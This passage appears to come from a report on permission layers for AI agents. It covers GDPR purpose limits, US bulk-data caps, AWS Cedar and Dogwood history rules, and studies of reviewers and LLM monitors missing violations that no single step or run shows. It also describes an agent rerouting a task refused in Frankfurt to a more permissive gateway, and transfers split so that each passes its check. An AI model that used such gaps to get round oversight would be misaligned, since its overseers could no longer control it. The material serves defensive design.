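The customer may then use the GDPR to ask for all the data the company holds on her, which includes the conflict report. If the same agent assembles the answer, the safest way to keep the report out is to make sure the agent can't open it.

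## Why approving each action separately is not enough

In Request D, the reply "Your payment is under review" reveals the suspicious-activity report if the agent sends that reply only to reported customers. A permission layer that checks replies one at a time will approve all of them, because the problem is visible only when replies to reported customers are compared with replies to other customers.

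Some legal rules apply to a single action, some apply to a history of actions, and some can only be checked by comparing several runs of the same task.

| What the rule is about | Regulatory example | What the layer needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The EU bans exports of many industrial goods to Russia | This shipment's contents and destination |
| A history of actions | The US limits the combined biometric data a company may sell to one Chinese firm in 12 months | Every earlier transfer to that firm |
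| A comparison of runs | The GDPR restricts using personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one | What the agent would have done without the data |

The limit on combined transfers comes from a US Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025). It bars US companies from selling or licensing "bulk" sensitive data to firms in China and five other countries. The Code of Federal Regulations (*Bulk*) defines biometric data as bulk once they cover more than 1,000 US persons "at any point in the preceding 12 months", adding up all transfers between the same two parties. Sending a file on 300 people may therefore be lawful in March but prohibited in June if it would bring the total above 1,000.

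Under the GDPR's purpose limitation, whether personal data may be used for a task depends partly on why it was collected. The German subsidiary collects employees' sick notes to administer sick pay, so it can label them "sick pay only" and refuse to open them for anything else. But suppose the agent has already read the notes for sick pay, and a manager then asks it to suggest three people for promotion. The list of names doesn't show whether a sick note influenced it. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the task with a different sick note and see whether the names change.

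### When every step passes its own check

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this type of problem a compositional authorisation failure. It consists of one run, or a set of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the whole violates an overall policy. Their overall policy has five parts:

- The agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- What it discloses depends only on information that the purpose covers.
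- Its outputs don't draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in forbidden ways.
- Its disclosures stay within people's consent, both one by one and in total.
- It uses delegated authority only after rechecking it.

A monitor with good enough records can check all of these except the second from a single run. To test the limit on total disclosure, the researchers gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task. Without a guard, 22 of 60 runs exceeded the limit even though each step was allowed. A guard that compared each step with the declared purpose still left 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total left none, and it didn't block any of 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never failed, even without a guard, so the risk depends on the model. The running total helped for the same reason that reading messages together helped in *Deny Without Disabling*.

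Human reviewers have the same difficulty. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains invoice rows that the user did not allow the agent to send.

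Their monitor catches this by tracking where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that it descends from everything the agent read to make it:

*ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …*

This is cautious, because the agent may not have used every input. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", which corresponds to this report's "undetermined".

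The researchers then asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
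| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the one-sentence summary over the log could be due to chance. Even with the summary, people approved almost a quarter of the violations, and the summary made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In a separate test with one agent, letting the monitor block actions itself reduced the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. A permission layer should therefore check the history itself where it can, rather than leave this to the person who approves the last step.

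### Dogwood: rules about earlier actions

Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what the agent did before. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions on earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the software first looks up the relevant events, then passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. Cedar still makes the decision, so a prohibition still overrides any permission.

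One rule in AWS's documentation says, in words:

*Permit a sale of shares only if, within the past hour, an approval went through for the same stock and the same number of shares.*

Other conditions count earlier events or add up their amounts. These totals can be wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. In an example from InfoQ, a company caps total transfers at $5,000, and three requests for $2,000 each arrive before any has finished. A rule that adds up only completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check. The rule would block the third request if it added up requested transfers instead.

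The way Cedar combines rules can also undo a limit. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private bank's agent that may trade at most $60,000 per session and must have looked up the price within the last 30 seconds. The tutorial writes both limits as permits. In Cedar, one matching permit is enough to allow an action, so under the printed rules a trade over the cap still goes through if the price is fresh. Another rule is meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but as printed it permits trading only if there has been no contact for 15 minutes. The bank should write each limit as a prohibition, such as "forbid the trade if the total would exceed $60,000".

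Even a correct Dogwood rule covers only one session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* defines a session as a series of calls that share an ID and an authenticated caller. The company's own software supplies the ID, and a new ID starts an empty history, so the bank's agent can trade another $60,000 in its next session. The company can instead give each user a permanent ID, but no condition can look back more than 24 hours. Changing a history rule also ends the open sessions and resets their totals.

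Two employees who use the same agent have separate histories, even if they supply the same ID. Sessions don't cross AWS accounts or regions either, so the subsidiary's gateway in Frankfurt has no record of what the parent's agent did in Ohio. It also has no record of what a supplier or customer does with a file after receiving it. Dogwood's roadmap includes rules that cover several agents and rules about what must *eventually* happen. The latter would come closer to expressing a legal duty.

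AWS also gives a healthcare example, in which an agent that has read a patient's record may not send anything outside for the rest of the session. This prevents leaks during the session, but it also blocks harmless messages. If the subsidiary used the same rule for sick notes, an agent that had opened one couldn't send an unrelated invoice until a new session began. The new session would lift the restriction even if the agent had kept the note in its long-term memory.

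Greenlight, AWS's newer proof service, runs before the agent starts work. It looks for sets of access rights that could together allow an unintended action, according to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026). CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports that it checks every possible order of tool calls, but that its access check covers only the gateway the company names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one.

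### Two lawful transfers that break a third country's law

Suppose the group also makes machines that operators unlock with a fingerprint, and the US parent has branches in London and Tokyo. A company in Shanghai wants to license fingerprint data to improve its sensors. Each branch's agent sends the company a file about machine operators in the United States. The operators have given every consent that British and Japanese law require, and the transfers meet the other conditions of those laws.

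| Date | Branch | US operators in the file | Local law | 12-month total | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | London | 700 | permits | 700 | not bulk |
| 2 September | Tokyo | 600 others | permits | 1,300 | prohibited |

A foreign branch is legally part of the American company, so US law treats both files as transfers between the same two parties. Neither file exceeds the limit alone, but together they do, so the September transfer is unlawful. If the Tokyo transfer had come first, the London transfer would have been unlawful instead. The US rule applies whether or not the operators consent.

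The applicability test would correctly find that US law covers both branches. But the Tokyo gateway would still allow the transfer, because London's file went out six months earlier through a gateway in another region. Dogwood can't fix this with a 24-hour window.

The company can fix this with a shared ledger of whose data it has sent to each recipient in the past 12 months. Before each transfer, its software counts the people on the ledger together with those in the new file and includes the total in the request. An ordinary Cedar rule can then forbid the transfer if the total is above 1,000. To avoid the problem with simultaneous calls, the ledger should record a transfer as soon as the layer approves it.

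The ledger has to count each person once, even if they appear in both files. If 400 of Tokyo's 600 operators were already in London's file, the total would be 900 and the transfer would stay below the limit. The ledger therefore needs to recognise the same person in both files, which makes it a store of personal data with its own privacy rules. Replacing names with codes would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it.

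A ledger can't track data after it reaches another organisation. If the London branch licensed all 1,300 operators' data to a Japanese company, that company could resell the data to Shanghai. US law addresses this through contracts. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a US company may not supply bulk data to a foreign advertising exchange unless the exchange commits not to resell the data to a country of concern. Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025) describes this commitment as a requirement for contracts with all non-US business partners that receive such data. When approving a transfer, a permission layer can check whether the contract has this clause, but it can't check whether the partner obeys it.

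### Violations that no single run contains

Checking a longer history of actions doesn't help when a rule depends on comparing separate runs. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. They compare two runs with the same free times. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but only the confidential reason for the busy slot differed between the runs, so that reason affected what the assistant disclosed.

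The policy can be stated as a condition on every pair of runs:

*same task and same permitted information ⇒ same disclosure*

A single run can't violate this condition, because it always matches itself. A monitor that checks each run separately and never raises a false alarm therefore has to approve every run and never detects a violation. This is true whether the monitor is a rule engine, a language model or a person.

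The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the policy's definition. The proof also assumes that the monitor *never* raises a false alarm. If some false alarms are allowed, a monitor can catch violations, for example by blocking everything the assistant sends after the assistant has read the reasons. AWS's healthcare rule works this way. A company must therefore choose between blocking some lawful actions and finding a way to compare runs.

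The researchers tested the argument by having nine language models judge the steps of the scheduling runs one by one, in ten scenarios repeated three times. Eight of the nine, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, approved every step in all 30 tests. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of the 30, but also in 1 of 30 harmless controls. All nine blocked an openly forbidden message every time, so the approvals weren't simply due to leniency. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models detected the violation in all 30 tests, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. A more capable judge would still need the second run, because the first doesn't contain the evidence.

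Pandey and colleagues also assessed six published designs for guarding agents, relying on descriptions of the designs without testing the software. The strongest design covered seven of the study's eight types of failure, but none of the six compared one run with another. The study's scenarios were artificial, so the results don't show how often such violations happen at real companies.

The company can compare runs, but this takes a lot of work. It has to copy the task into a test environment, change only the protected fact, and run the agent again without sending any real messages. A model's answers also vary at random, so a single different answer is weak evidence of a leak. The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way and found no leaks in 80 episodes, but the leak rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes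 without a leak.

Somebody also has to decide which differences matter. The audit's first analysis reported a leak because its software counted a word in the replies, but the assistant had offered the same times in both conditions.

Keeping the protected fact away from the agent is often easier. A calendar tool can return only "free" or "busy", and the subsidiary can start a separate agent for promotions that has no access to sick notes or to the first agent's memory. The agent can't use a fact it never received, so an ordinary rule about one action, such as "this agent may not open that file", replaces the comparison. However, the agent also loses any withheld information that would have been useful and lawful to consider.

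### Routing work to a more permissive country

A company with offices in several countries can send a task to a country where the law allows it. Suppose a German subsidiary's gateway in Frankfurt blocks an analysis of customer data, but a sister company's gateway in Singapore would allow it. Whether the group may use the Singapore gateway depends first on whether moving the task changes which law applies, and often it doesn't. The GDPR covers the German subsidiary's activities wherever the servers are, so it would still apply if the subsidiary ran its analysis in Singapore.

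If the applicable law does change, there are good arguments that the choice is legitimate. Legislatures limit the territory their laws cover, and a company that acts outside that territory respects that limit. EU law lets most businesses choose the law that governs their contracts. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple registered their company in England, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The Court of Justice held that choosing the country with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse.

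Other rules and cases point the opposite way. In 1878 France's highest civil court refused to recognise the remarriage of the Princess de Bauffremont, who had become a citizen of a German duchy to escape the French ban on divorce. Lawyers call such a move *fraude à la loi*, or evasion of the law. Under EU contract law, the parties can't avoid a country's mandatory rules by choosing foreign law if everything else about the contract is connected to that country. Customers protected by a data-protection law usually have no say in where the company sends the work.

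Agents make this objection stronger. Opening a foreign office takes months and costs money, which limits how often companies move to avoid a law. An agent can choose a different country for every tool call at almost no cost, so a territorial limit that worked when moving was expensive may protect very little.

Much depends on whether any real activity moves to the other country. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), a tax case, the Court of Justice distinguished genuine foreign companies, with premises and staff, from "wholly artificial arrangements". By analogy, a Singapore team that serves Asian customers has a real reason to do the analysis there. The arrangement looks artificial if a server receives a German file, runs only the step that was refused in Frankfurt and sends back the result. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a real office that takes on the task only because its local law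 is laxer.

Under some laws, whether an action is legal can depend on its motive. The US rule on bulk data, for example, also prohibits transactions whose purpose is to evade it. In the fingerprint example, the Tokyo branch could wait until London's transfer is more than 12 months old, which arguably just follows the limit as written. Sending its file through a newly created company to keep the totals separate would be hard to explain as anything but evasion.

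A company can test its own motive by rerunning the agent's decision, as it would for a sanctions refusal, but with both countries given the same rules. If the agent then chooses Frankfurt instead of Singapore, the difference in law decided the route. That doesn't make the route unlawful under *Centros*, but it would be damaging evidence under a rule against evasion.

If a gateway in Frankfurt refuses an agent's request, the agent may try the next tool on its list, which may run in Singapore. The group would struggle to defend this as a choice of law if nobody with authority made it. Its lawyers should approve the possible routes in advance, with a business reason for each, and the agent should choose only among those. A refusal on legal grounds should also block the same task at every other gateway in the group until a lawyer has reviewed it.
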